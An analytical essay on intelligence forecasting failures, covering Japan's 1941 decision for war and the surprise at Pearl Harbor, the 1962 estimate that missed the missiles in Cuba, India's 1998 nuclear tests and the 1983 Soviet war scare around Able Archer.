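An example with invented numbers shows how a government's reasoning can lead it into such a war. Suppose Japan's leaders value keeping their empire with secure oil at 100, losing everything at 0, and a settlement on American terms at 15. They believe a war begun now has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a negotiated peace worth 100 and a 75 per cent chance of ending in defeat. If they wait a year, the chance that a war ends in that peace falls to 5 per cent, and the settlement on offer will be worth only 10.

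| Choice | Value to Japan's leaders (invented) | Value an American official assumes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 15 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then take the better of settling and fighting | 10 | 45 |
| Fight now | 25 | 25 |

Japan's leaders prefer to fight, although they expect to lose three times out of four. The American official accepts the same odds but predicts a settlement, because he thinks Japan could live quite well without China if trade resumed. He underestimates how bad a settlement seems to Japan's leaders, and studying factories or fleets would not correct this mistake.

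The example also shows why pressure can fail. An embargo makes waiting worse for Japan, and American rearmament reduces its chances in a later war, but neither has much effect on its chances in the first months of a war it starts now. In the autumn of 1941, the United States was sending a few dozen B-17 bombers to the Philippines to deter Japan. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, later argued that announcing such a policy before the forces were in place had made an early strike more attractive.

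Some Japanese leaders saw almost no value in a settlement. Nagano told the September conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that submission would ruin it spiritually as well. On that view, almost any chance of success would have justified a war.

### Why Americans expected caution

American officials mostly judged Japan's intentions by comparing the two countries' strength. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Japan had failed to defeat China in four years of war. Acheson said before the attack that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from a war with the United States, and Stimson thought the Japanese were too sensible to get into one. The State Department's *Memorandum by Mr. Alger Hiss*, from July 1941, relayed the opinion of an American in Beijing that there was only the remotest danger of war and that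 pressure on Japan could work. As late as 29 November, G-2 described American naval power and the economic blockade as "primary deterrents".

Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's adviser on political relations, was unusually confident that Japan would not attack a stronger power. In 1941, in his *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations*, he told Hull that Japan was in no position to attack the Russians, the British and Dutch, or the United States with any expectation of success. In a later memorandum, dated 27 November and often quoted by historians, he offered odds of five to one against war by 15 December. Those odds imply about a one in six chance of war, so he had not ruled it out, but he gave them on the same day as the navy's war warning.

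His assessment of Japan's weakness was largely correct, but he treated that weakness only as a reason for Japan to hold back, when it was also a reason to act before the weakness grew. Some Americans saw this. On 2 November G-2 analysts wrote that Japan was reluctant to fight the United States but that its political and economic position required it to act. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, cabled at about the same time that Japan might make an "all-out, do-or-die attempt" to free itself from embargoes, even at the risk of national suicide. Grew was describing how Japanese leaders saw their alternatives, which nobody could have learned from production figures.

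Prejudice added to this overconfidence. In the CIA study *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, A. R. Northridge recalled that Americans commonly believed the Japanese could copy but not invent, made only shoddy goods, and were hopeless pilots because of poor eyesight and slow reactions. According to one popular story, the Japanese had built warships from stolen British plans that contained deliberate errors, and the ships had capsized at launch.

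Military observers in China, by contrast, had been impressed by the Japanese army's air force, its artillery and its ability to move large forces over difficult ground. Stobie adds that intelligence agencies at home discounted many such reports because they shared the prevailing racism. The stereotypes probably affected the judgment about Hawaii more than the judgment about war. The gap in industrial strength had already persuaded many people that Japan would not start a war, but an official who despised Japanese pilots had much less reason to imagine that they could cross the Pacific and cripple a fleet.

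### Whether the choice was irrational

Historians have been nearly as scornful of the decision as Acheson was. Samuel Eliot Morison called it a strategic imbecility, and Raymond Aron called it senseless. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom Record quotes, disagrees. He found that Japan's leaders debated long and painfully between two repugnant alternatives, and he thinks their choice was rational in the usual academic sense, because it was a conscious calculation that served a consistent set of values. Record largely agrees about the dilemma. He attributes the decision to pride and the threat of economic destruction, but also blames Japan's leaders for the years of aggression that left them with such bad options.

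Sagan's case is persuasive on the leaders' preferences but less so on their beliefs, which his standard does not examine. The army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy and regarded a war with it as the navy's responsibility. Many officers thought Americans were too soft and divided to bear a long war. At the liaison conferences, the leaders also avoided openly discussing defeat and its consequences. In the invented example, defeat scores 0, only a little below a settlement. If the leaders had faced the prospect of burned cities and foreign occupation and scored defeat at −100, fighting would have been worth −50, and settling would have been much better.

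Japan's attack on American territory is harder to justify than its decision to go south. Roosevelt had worried for months that Japan would attack only British and Dutch colonies, because he did not know how to persuade Congress to fight for them. In August the House had extended conscription by one vote. Japanese naval leaders were certain that the United States would fight if Britain did, and they did not want to leave the Philippines and an intact American fleet on their flank. They may have been right about Roosevelt, who promised the British his support a few days before the attack, but they seem to have given no thought to Congress. Their plan for ending the war depended on Americans losing interest in it, but the raid on Pearl Harbor united the country behind fighting until Japan was defeated.

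Japan's decision to attack was a gamble that outsiders could have understood, and its worst flaw was a misjudgment of American intentions. Labeling it "irrational" mainly made it harder to forecast. Wohlstetter, as Record quotes her, thought Japan's expectation of a short war was quite unreal, but she still understood that its leaders saw war as the only way to avoid losing their status or their national aims.

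### Why the attack on Hawaii was a surprise

Wohlstetter asked why a country with so many warnings was so unprepared. She rejected the charge that Roosevelt had plotted to let the attack happen, and she did not think negligence by the commanders in Hawaii was enough to explain it. In her view, American officials had too much information, and the important parts seem obvious only in hindsight. She therefore reconstructed what they had seen at the time. The evidence was scattered across several agencies, and routine delays and security rules kept some of it from circulating. The rest was mixed with distracting reports about south-east Asia and Siberia, and nobody at the centre put all the evidence together.

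Expectations played a large part in this, as they did in Stalin's case. In his foreword to the book, Schelling calls the danger "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on threats that are familiar rather than likely.

Johnson, in *What Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, gives details that support her. He was a historian at the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service. In 1941 couriers carried decrypts around Washington in locked bags, and the president and a handful of officials had a few minutes to read each one before handing it back. These readers had no files to compare the decrypts with. Johnson could find only one officer in G-2 trying to combine the sources on the Far East.

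This system's best-known failure was its handling of the "bomb plot" message, which American stations intercepted in September 1941. The message showed an unusual Japanese interest in exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Consular codes had a low priority, so nobody decrypted it until October, and its readers then thought Japan was preparing for sabotage. Laurance Safford, the navy's senior codebreaker, drafted a blunt warning for Admiral Husband Kimmel, the commander of the Pacific Fleet. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the chief of war plans, had taken control of such decisions and blocked the warning.

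Wohlstetter's critics reply that there was very little evidence about Hawaii to assemble. Purple carried diplomatic messages, not military plans. The Japanese navy's operational code, JN-25, might have revealed where the carriers were, but the Americans could not read it until early 1942. Layton complained that the US Navy had moved its codebreakers in Hawaii from JN-25 to another code, which they never broke. The historian David Kahn, whom Stobie cites, stressed the lack of highly placed agents in Japan. The US government had also forbidden reconnaissance flights near Japan and its Pacific islands, for fear of provoking an incident, and approved the first flight over the islands only in November.

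Even a good agent might have failed to learn that Japan would attack Hawaii. According to Stobie, Tojo learned the details of the operation only after the war had begun. Some copies of the Japanese fleet's order left out the plan for attacking the American fleet.

Gordon Prange, who spent decades studying the attack, took the opposite view and thought the Americans had collected plenty of intelligence but interpreted it badly. He put most of the blame on Kimmel and his army counterpart in Hawaii, who had received enough warning of war to be on alert. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* disputes this and argues that American diplomatic and strategic miscalculation had made the attack possible.

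These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different questions. Wohlstetter's account works well for the approach of war, on which there was abundant but conflicting evidence. The critics are more convincing on Hawaii. Besides the bomb plot message, the most direct warning was Grew's report in January of a rumour, heard by the Peruvian minister in Tokyo, that Japan planned a mass surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the Americans had no adequate means in Japan of investigating the rumour. Perfect sorting of the evidence would have put the rumour and the bomb plot message together, which might have justified more air patrols but would not have revealed the date of an attack.

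One anecdote suggests that someone could have imagined the raid without secret information. Northridge describes a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii. The professor had worked this out from the newspapers. The story is weak evidence, since Northridge does not name him and nobody counted similar predictions that proved wrong.

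Imagination would have helped Kimmel most when his codebreakers lost track of four Japanese carriers. The Japanese navy changed its ships' radio call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the strike force kept radio silence as it crossed the Pacific. A few days before the attack, the codebreakers told Kimmel that they did not know where the four carriers were. He and Layton concluded that some carriers were moving south and the rest were safe in home waters. Kimmel sent reinforcements to Wake and Midway and ordered reconnaissance flights to the south of Hawaii, but the carriers came from the north.

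## Mirror imaging and the missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. Soviet leaders had approved the deployment in June, and the first missiles were already arriving. Critics have often blamed the mistake on mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary weighs risks and goals as the analyst would in its place. They are partly right, but the mistake involved several errors, some of which had little to do with how Americans think.

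### Borrowed assumptions

An analyst can project his own goals onto a rival, assuming that it wants what his government would want, such as trade rather than prestige. He can project his tolerance of risk, assuming that the rival would refuse a gamble that he would refuse. He can also project his picture of his own country, assuming that a threat he knows to be serious will look serious to the rival. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the others are right. A leader with ordinary goals and an ordinary fear of war may still do something astonishing if he thinks the other side will not react.

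The opposite error is to treat the rival as too alien or irrational to be moved by ordinary reasons. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. The staff soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems that, he wrote, a Stalin or a Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day". Analysts who have learned to distrust mirror imaging are probably more prone to this error, because assuming that a rival is different is the easiest way to avoid assuming that he thinks as they do.

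### The estimate of 19 September

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba had surged since July. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) reports 125 voyages with military cargo between late July and mid- to late October, compared with about two shiploads a month in the first half of the year. By mid-September the agencies knew of at least nine surface-to-air missile sites, eight missile boats and about 4,200 Soviet military technicians.

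They gave their interpretation in SNIE 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). It has five conclusions, one of which concerns the likely reaction in Latin America. The other four run as follows:

- Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. The Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke the American intervention they wanted to deter.
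- The weapons delivered so far were improving Cuba's air and coastal defences. A more secure Castro would be bolder in promoting revolution elsewhere in Latin America.
- Moscow might be tempted to add more offensive weapons, such as light bombers, submarines or short-range missiles, if it thought it could do so without an American military reaction.
- Medium- and intermediate-range missiles, or a submarine base, would bring Moscow a considerable military advantage. The submarine base was the likelier of the two, but either would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would mean accepting far more risk than Moscow had accepted before.

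The estimators had no direct evidence of missiles, Kent explained, so they inferred what Moscow would do from its past behavior and its likely view of the risks. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. Americans were furious about a Communist government in Cuba, and the estimators thought Moscow must know it. The pattern of Soviet foreign policy, in Kent's phrase, "shouted out its negative", meaning that it pointed against a deployment.

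Only the claim about what Moscow knew is clearly mirror imaging. The argument from precedent was based on Soviet behaviour, not American, but its premise was false. Amy Zegart, a political scientist writing for the Hoover Institution (2012), notes that the estimators relied on the Soviets never having placed such missiles even in their satellite states. The Soviets had in fact briefly deployed nuclear missiles to East Germany in 1959. A US working group had reported by January 1961 that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have moved there, but its finding did not appear in the estimate, for reasons that remain unclear.

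The estimators also expected a missile base to need a "conspicuously larger" number of Soviet personnel than the 4,000 or so they believed were in Cuba. The Soviet force was actually 41,900 strong, and American intelligence did not learn its full size for 25 years. Even an analyst who understood Khrushchev perfectly would have had the wrong facts on both points.

### The reports and the photographs

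Kent maintained that the estimators had weighed the little evidence they had with open minds. The dates mostly support him. In the CIA's *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), the agency's inspector general counted 85 reports of suspected missile activity that went out between 23 August and 14 October. He listed eight as especially significant signs of offensive missiles. The first of them went out on 20 September, a day after the agencies approved the estimate. Kent thought that no more than two, or possibly three, of the eight "should have stopped the clock". These are five of them:

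| Date of the sighting or remark | Date the report went out | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 23 September | 20 metal cylinders, up to 50 feet long, at a Cuban port |
| 9 September | 20 September | A boast by Castro's pilot about mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets |
| 12 September | 21 September | Soviet trucks in Havana pulling trailers 65 to 70 feet long |
| 17 September | 1 October | A military convoy with covered tubes on the road to San Cristóbal, in western Cuba |
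| 19 September | 2 October | Rockets more than 20 metres long unloaded at the port of Mariel |

Reports of sightings in Cuba took about 19 days on average to reach readers in Washington. Agents on the island had to send their letters in secret writing, and refugees had to escape before anyone could question them.

Analysts also had good reason to be sceptical. A review by the CIA officer Richard Lehman, which the inspector general quoted, found 282 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before July 1962, all of them false or mistaken. Photographic interpreters checked 138 reports between May and early October. Only three described missile activity that the interpreters could not link to air-defence or coastal missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three.

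Kent's defence is weaker for the weeks after 19 September. When the report from Mariel came in, headquarters staff added a comment that the source had more likely seen air-defence missiles, which are only about 10 metres long. The inspector general found that their only basis for this was the estimators' judgment and photographs from 29 August. He found no other distorted reports, but this one probably described ballistic missiles.

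Kent also wrote that the new information promptly reached the important customers as current intelligence. The raw reports circulated widely, but none of the eight appeared in an intelligence publication, partly because the White House had restricted what the agencies could publish about offensive weapons in Cuba. None appeared in the president's daily checklist either, although the restriction did not apply to it.

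His argument from aerial photography has a larger flaw. He recalled that the September photographs had repeatedly "made fools of ground observers". Absher (2009), in *Mind-Sets and Missiles*, points out that no U-2 reconnaissance aircraft flew over the interior of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, feared the diplomatic consequences if the new air-defence missiles shot one down, and bad weather delayed the coastal flights they did allow.

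Absher was a junior analyst on Kent's staff. He remembers Kent asking everyone at a meeting, just before the agencies approved the estimate, whether they shared CIA director John McCone's conviction that missiles were on their way. Nobody did. Absher says that he and his colleagues assumed someone had searched from the air and found nothing.

An extra flight might not have changed the estimate, because the Soviets started work at San Cristóbal only between 15 and 20 September. But it could well have exposed the site before mid-October. A U-2 finally crossed western Cuba on 14 October, and by the next evening interpreters studying its photographs had found medium-range missiles near San Cristóbal. Kennedy's staff told him on the 16th.

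### How McCone reached the right answer

The inspector general looked for evidence that only McCone had seen and found none. On 10 August McCone was already telling senior officials that the Soviet cargoes might include medium-range missiles. By 23 August he was basing his argument on the air-defence missiles the Soviets were installing. The system was extensive and costly but did not seem to be guarding airfields, so he concluded that its purpose was to keep the U-2s away while something more important arrived. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon in France that the defences might be "for purpose of insuring secrecy of some offensive capability".

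The estimators knew about the same defences and took them as evidence that Moscow wanted to protect Castro. The inspector general criticised them for never asking whether anyone would build such an expensive system against a "nebulous invasion threat", especially when the system could not stop a determined invader. The criticism is fair. The air-defence missiles, like the German army on Stalin's border, fitted either explanation, so their scale and cost were more informative than their presence.

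McCone's success is only weak evidence for his method, because someone who always suspects the worst will occasionally be right. Zegart thinks the system should have made more room for him, but she describes him as an anticommunist who constantly saw signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. His argument also involved some mirror imaging, since he assumed that Soviet planners would not spend so much on air defence without a reason that made sense to him.

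### Was Khrushchev or the estimate at fault?

Kent conceded that the estimate had reached the wrong conclusion, but he argued that the real mistake was Khrushchev's. The agencies had missed the decision to send the missiles, he wrote, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The estimators had correctly predicted that missiles in Cuba would provoke a dangerous American reaction. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove them, Kent took it as an admission that Khrushchev had misjudged the United States, and as a kind of belated validation of the estimate.

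This argument has some merit. According to Absher, two of Khrushchev's most senior colleagues had warned him in May. Anastas Mikoyan doubted that the operation would stay secret or that the Americans would accept the missiles, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, predicted a political explosion in the United States. The American estimators therefore reasoned much as some well-informed men in Moscow did. Kent's suggestion that an "aberrant faction" of the leadership had briefly prevailed is harder to accept, because the ruling Presidium approved the plan unanimously on 10 June.

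But an estimate should forecast what a rival will do, including his mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimators were 80 per cent sure Khrushchev understood how Washington would react. They put the chance of his sending missiles at 2 per cent if he understood and 50 per cent if he did not. The overall chance is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50, or about 12 per cent, and 10 points of that come from the possibility that he was wrong about America. A 12 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba might have justified the risk of more U-2 flights. Kent in effect assumed that the chance of a Soviet misjudgment was close to zero.

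It is also debatable how foolish Khrushchev's gamble was. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) explains that Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to deter the United States from acting when it learned of them. He planned to reveal them after the November elections. The estimators apparently never considered that he might avoid American intervention this way. American photo interpreters found the missiles only days before they were ready to fire, after more than five weeks without a flight over Cuba's interior. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have accepted working missiles, but Khrushchev came so close to getting them ready undetected that his plan is poor evidence that he had lost touch with reality.

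Smith, writing in the CIA's journal, is most critical of the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. He found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had challenged it. The estimators knew they should see the world through Soviet eyes, but in his view they imagined a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. He thinks checking this assumption might have led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how it felt. Kennedy issued public warnings on 4 and 13 September, but by then the operation was well under way, and Absher doubts that Khrushchev could have reversed it because of warnings alone. Someone would have had to check the assumption in the spring to have much chance of preventing the deployment, though a later check could still have made the estimate less confident.

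Kent ended by wondering how the Kremlin learned about America, a question that would have been more useful to ask before the estimate was written. He suspected that Soviet leaders trusted stolen documents more than an ambassador's reports of what he read in the newspapers.

Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, thought American intelligence had done its job by finding the missiles in time, but he blamed the failure to predict them on a lack of empathy. He believed the analysts did not appreciate how strongly the Soviets wanted to defend Cuba and deter an attack on it. The estimators had, however, named the defence of Castro as Moscow's main purpose. Kent admitted they had missed the possibility that the Soviets might try to strengthen the deterrent with long-range missiles and still call them defensive.

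Americans probably found it hard to take the fear of invasion seriously enough. The inspector general called the threat "nebulous" while the CIA was taking part in Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign to overthrow Castro. By Absher's account, the operation came to involve some 600 CIA staff.

How much empathy would have helped depends on Khrushchev's motives, which historians dispute. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and mainly feared losing Cuba. Absher thinks he saw Kennedy as weak and mainly wanted to offset the American lead in missiles, with fear of invasion a lesser motive. If Absher is right, the estimators had already identified the main attraction when they wrote of a "considerable military advantage", but they misjudged how risky the move looked from Moscow.

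### Four estimates with one answer

Zegart puts less weight on psychology and argues that the procedure for producing estimates favoured consistency. Repeating an earlier judgment needed no special justification, but changing it meant persuading every agency to abandon a position it had already agreed to. The agencies produced four estimates on Cuba between January and September 1962. All four discounted the possibility of a Soviet offensive base, even after the arms shipments had multiplied, and none contained a dissent on the point, although McCone was arguing the opposite in meetings and cables. In her account, the process moved from evidence to judgments, so it had no place for a director who had a hypothesis and was still looking for the evidence.

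This explains well why the judgment survived the summer. It explains less well the meeting Absher describes, where Kent asked each person by name, down to the junior Cuba analyst, and found nobody who agreed with McCone. If procedure had been suppressing a minority view in that office, someone should have voiced it then. In the CIA's *Additional Inspector General Conclusions on Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), the inspector general added that many intelligence officers, not just the estimators, were used to predicting the future from the past and "simply believed it couldn't happen".

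### When the label explains an error

After any failed forecast, a critic can say that the analyst assumed the rival was too much like himself. To explain the error, the critic should find that assumption in what the analyst wrote beforehand and show that knowledge of this particular rival would have pointed to a different answer. He should also consider the times the same assumption led to a correct forecast. Kent assumed that a foreign leader was sane, consulted advisers, understood his country's traditional interests and was well informed, and he said that hundreds of correct estimates rested on such premises. He did not list those estimates, but it is difficult to see how anyone could forecast a government's behaviour without similar assumptions.

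By this standard, mirror imaging explains part of the Cuban error. The estimators wrote that the Soviets "evidently" recognised the danger of American intervention, but they had little evidence of what Moscow recognised. Mirror imaging does not explain the argument from Soviet precedent, the overlooked missiles in East Germany or the uncounted troops. American officials who expected Japan to back down in 1941 are a clearer case, since they said beforehand that no rational Japanese could choose war with the United States.

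India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are harder to classify. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". It took office in March and began testing on 11 May. American intelligence gave no warning. "We did not get it right. Period," said the CIA's director (Tenet (1998), *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*). He had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why.

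Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence and policy officials had both expected the BJP to behave "as we behave". They thought a party would say one thing in a campaign and do another in office, and they could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of restraint. Jeremiah thought the BJP had a reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days. India's ambassador, Naresh Chandra, gave PBS a non-economic motive. He said critics were claiming that India's nuclear option was on "artificial life support", and that without tests its neighbours might think it of no military consequence.

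This looks like a mistaken assumption about goals, but other explanations could account for much of it. Best (1998) recounts in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that Indian leaders had told American officials they were reviewing their security policy and would do nothing rash. Only a few ministers and officials seem to have known of the plan.

India also had practice at hiding its preparations. In late 1995 US agencies detected signs of a coming test in satellite photographs that were, according to Burr (2013), "as clear as mud". American diplomats protested and no test followed, but the protest may have taught the Indians what the satellites could detect. In 1998 the Indians avoided such preparations, and the Americans had one analyst regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah said that American failure and Indian success were "about equal" in causing the surprise.

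His diagnosis also came after the event, and the government did not publish his report that summer, so outsiders could not compare it with what the analysts had written. His recommendations included using outside experts more systematically. They might have helped, though Best quotes one respected scholar of India who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by "going openly nuclear".

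Believing the manifesto would not have been enough either. Chandra insisted after the tests that India had still not decided to induct nuclear weapons into its arsenal. An analyst who believed the manifesto would have expected a larger step than the one India admitted to, but would at least have had a reason to ask for more photographs of the test site.

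## How each side misread the other's fear in 1983

In 1983 Soviet intelligence officers were searching Western capitals for signs that the United States was about to launch a nuclear attack. The United States was not planning one. American analysts noticed much of the Soviet alarm but judged it to be mostly propaganda. In 1990 a presidential advisory board that had spent a year studying the secret files concluded that the analysts had been far too sure of this. Some historians who have worked in East European archives think the analysts were closer to the truth than the board was.

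### What the KGB told its stations to watch

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told a conference of his officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The fullest American account of what followed is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the government released in 2015 with many deletions. Andropov made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority for the first time, and gave a special unit until November to draft instructions for KGB stations abroad. The resulting operation became known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

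Soviet leaders had some reason to feel exposed. Most of their missile submarines were usually in port, and none of their long-range bombers was ready for immediate take-off. NATO was also about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Their fear of American intentions rested partly on a mistake about the missile's range. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

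KGB officers in the United States had to watch the president's airborne command post and the airfields it used, the federal emergency agency, and the National Security Council. They also had to track money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The London station's list came to include banks, post offices, slaughterhouses, blood drives and the air base at Greenham Common, where American cruise missiles were due to arrive. A February 1983 directive estimated that NATO would strike seven to ten days after its preliminary decision to attack. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before.

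None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was near, and two told the station head that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984 it took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to headquarters as a matter "of strategic importance". That month, headquarters praised the station's report on a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting.

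KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell when an item had come from the morning paper. Each report seemed to support the fears that had prompted the request, and headquarters then asked for more. The London officers exaggerated an American threat under much milder pressure than Golikov had faced in 1941, when he played down the German threat to suit Stalin. They often missed the fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to remind them. The most striking examples date from the spring of 1984, so they are better evidence of how the system could inflate a fear than of what Soviet leaders had read by November 1983.

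### A score for the danger of attack

The KGB also tried to measure the danger with a computer model. In the late 1970s it told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without one, and it began using the model in 1979. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model used 40,000 weighted data items. Its designers reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

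The model's designers fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The approximate score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

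A score like this measures relative strength. KGB analysts turned it into a forecast of American behaviour by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. More data could not have corrected that assumption. The United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. But the assumption came naturally to Soviet planners, probably in part through mirror imaging, because their own doctrine held that the side that launched a massed nuclear strike first would gain an overwhelming advantage.

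It is unclear how much the model influenced anyone. The board suspected that the model appealed to the Politburo because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, but found no evidence that it was tied to military plans. The score of 45 also comes from 1984, after the most dangerous moment had passed.

### What NATO rehearsed in November

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise in which NATO headquarters from Turkey to England practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The staffs exchanged messages about an imaginary war. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) outlines that year's scenario, in which a conflict in Yemen between clients of the superpowers spreads and Soviet forces overrun Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

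NATO had made the 1983 exercise more realistic. According to a British report quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces started at General Alert. This time the staffs moved them from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as they would before a real war.

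The exercise also concluded months of NATO manoeuvres in which some 19,000 American troops had deployed to Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Relations were unusually bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner at the end of August, and the United States had invaded Grenada in late October.

The Soviet reaction was much stronger than in earlier years:

- Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness.
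- The Soviet air army in Poland also went on alert, with what a later American report called "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- The air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier exercises in the series.
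- On 8 or 9 November the KGB ordered its stations in western Europe to report on the increased alert at US bases and to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

The alert apparently ended on 11 November. American intelligence saw no sign of the large-scale mobilisation that most analysts expected to precede a Soviet attack on NATO.

The dates of the exercise are disputed. The British report gives 2 to 11 November and the board gives 7 to 11 November. A letter to the journal *Survival*, republished as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), cites a US Air Force after-action report as evidence against the 2 November start. If the exercise began on 7 November, Soviet aircraft went on alert five days earlier. Their commanders would have been acting on what they expected NATO to do, since the board thought that Moscow had advance notice and that it expected the exercise sometime between 3 and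 11 November.

### The decision not to raise the American alert

Leonard Perroots was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe. On the morning of 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on alert, and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the alert was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether he should raise the readiness of his own forces. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence to justify doing so.

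Perroots described the exchange in a January 1989 letter, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war scare reproduces. The report on the air army in Poland had reached him only in December 1983. The pause in flying had also attracted little notice, because it ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known in time what he later found out.

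Years later, Oleg Gordievsky reported that analysts in Moscow had expected a real attack to begin from the NATO alert stage known as Orange. Gordievsky had been second in command at the KGB's London station while secretly working for the British, and he defected in 1985. NATO was simulating Orange when Minter asked his question, so a real American alert at that moment could have looked to those analysts like the step they were waiting for.

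The board credited the officers with acting correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". More information might have led Perroots to a worse decision. The report from Poland alone was a strong reason to raise the American alert, and nobody had told him that the Soviets might be afraid. He would have needed both pieces of information to see why waiting was safer.

Officials in Washington learned of part of the alert while it was still going on. The National Intelligence Daily's *USSR-East Germany Air Units Alerted* (1983), an item in a secret bulletin dated 10 November, called the alert unusual in its breadth and use of strike aircraft. The writers thought the Soviets were using the exercise to train, because the alert seemed confined to air units. They also reported that Soviet commanders had orders to carry out the measures quietly, under the guise of routine training. Such secrecy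 fits badly with a show of alarm for Western audiences, though an air force might also hide a drill to make it realistic.

### The American estimates of 1984

American analysts had good reasons to suspect propaganda. Moscow wanted to stop the Pershing deployment, and fear of war among western Europeans would strengthen the protests against the missiles. It also disliked Reagan and would have been glad to see him lose the November 1984 election. At a warning meeting that April, recorded in the National Intelligence Council's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* (1984), most participants thought that Moscow's use of the war scare was "almost entirely manipulative". They compared it with Soviet campaigns in the 1920s and the early Cold War. One participant strongly disagreed and argued that those earlier scares had been sincere too, even if they were not always accurate.

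The majority view prevailed in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), an SNIE issued in May. The agencies believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They gave three main reasons:

- Soviet forces as a whole had not gone to combat readiness.
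- Soviet diplomatic messages did not sound frightened or belligerent.
- Moscow had avoided confrontation on several occasions. It had not retaliated, for example, when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March.

The first reason would have been stronger if American intelligence had known how a frightened Soviet military behaved. The board pointed out that nobody had seen a general Soviet alert since the Second World War. It also found signs of a dangerous assumption that units had not raised their readiness if there was no information on them. The third reason hardly helps distinguish between the two explanations, because a government that fears an attack may be especially careful to avoid provoking one, as Stalin was in June 1941.

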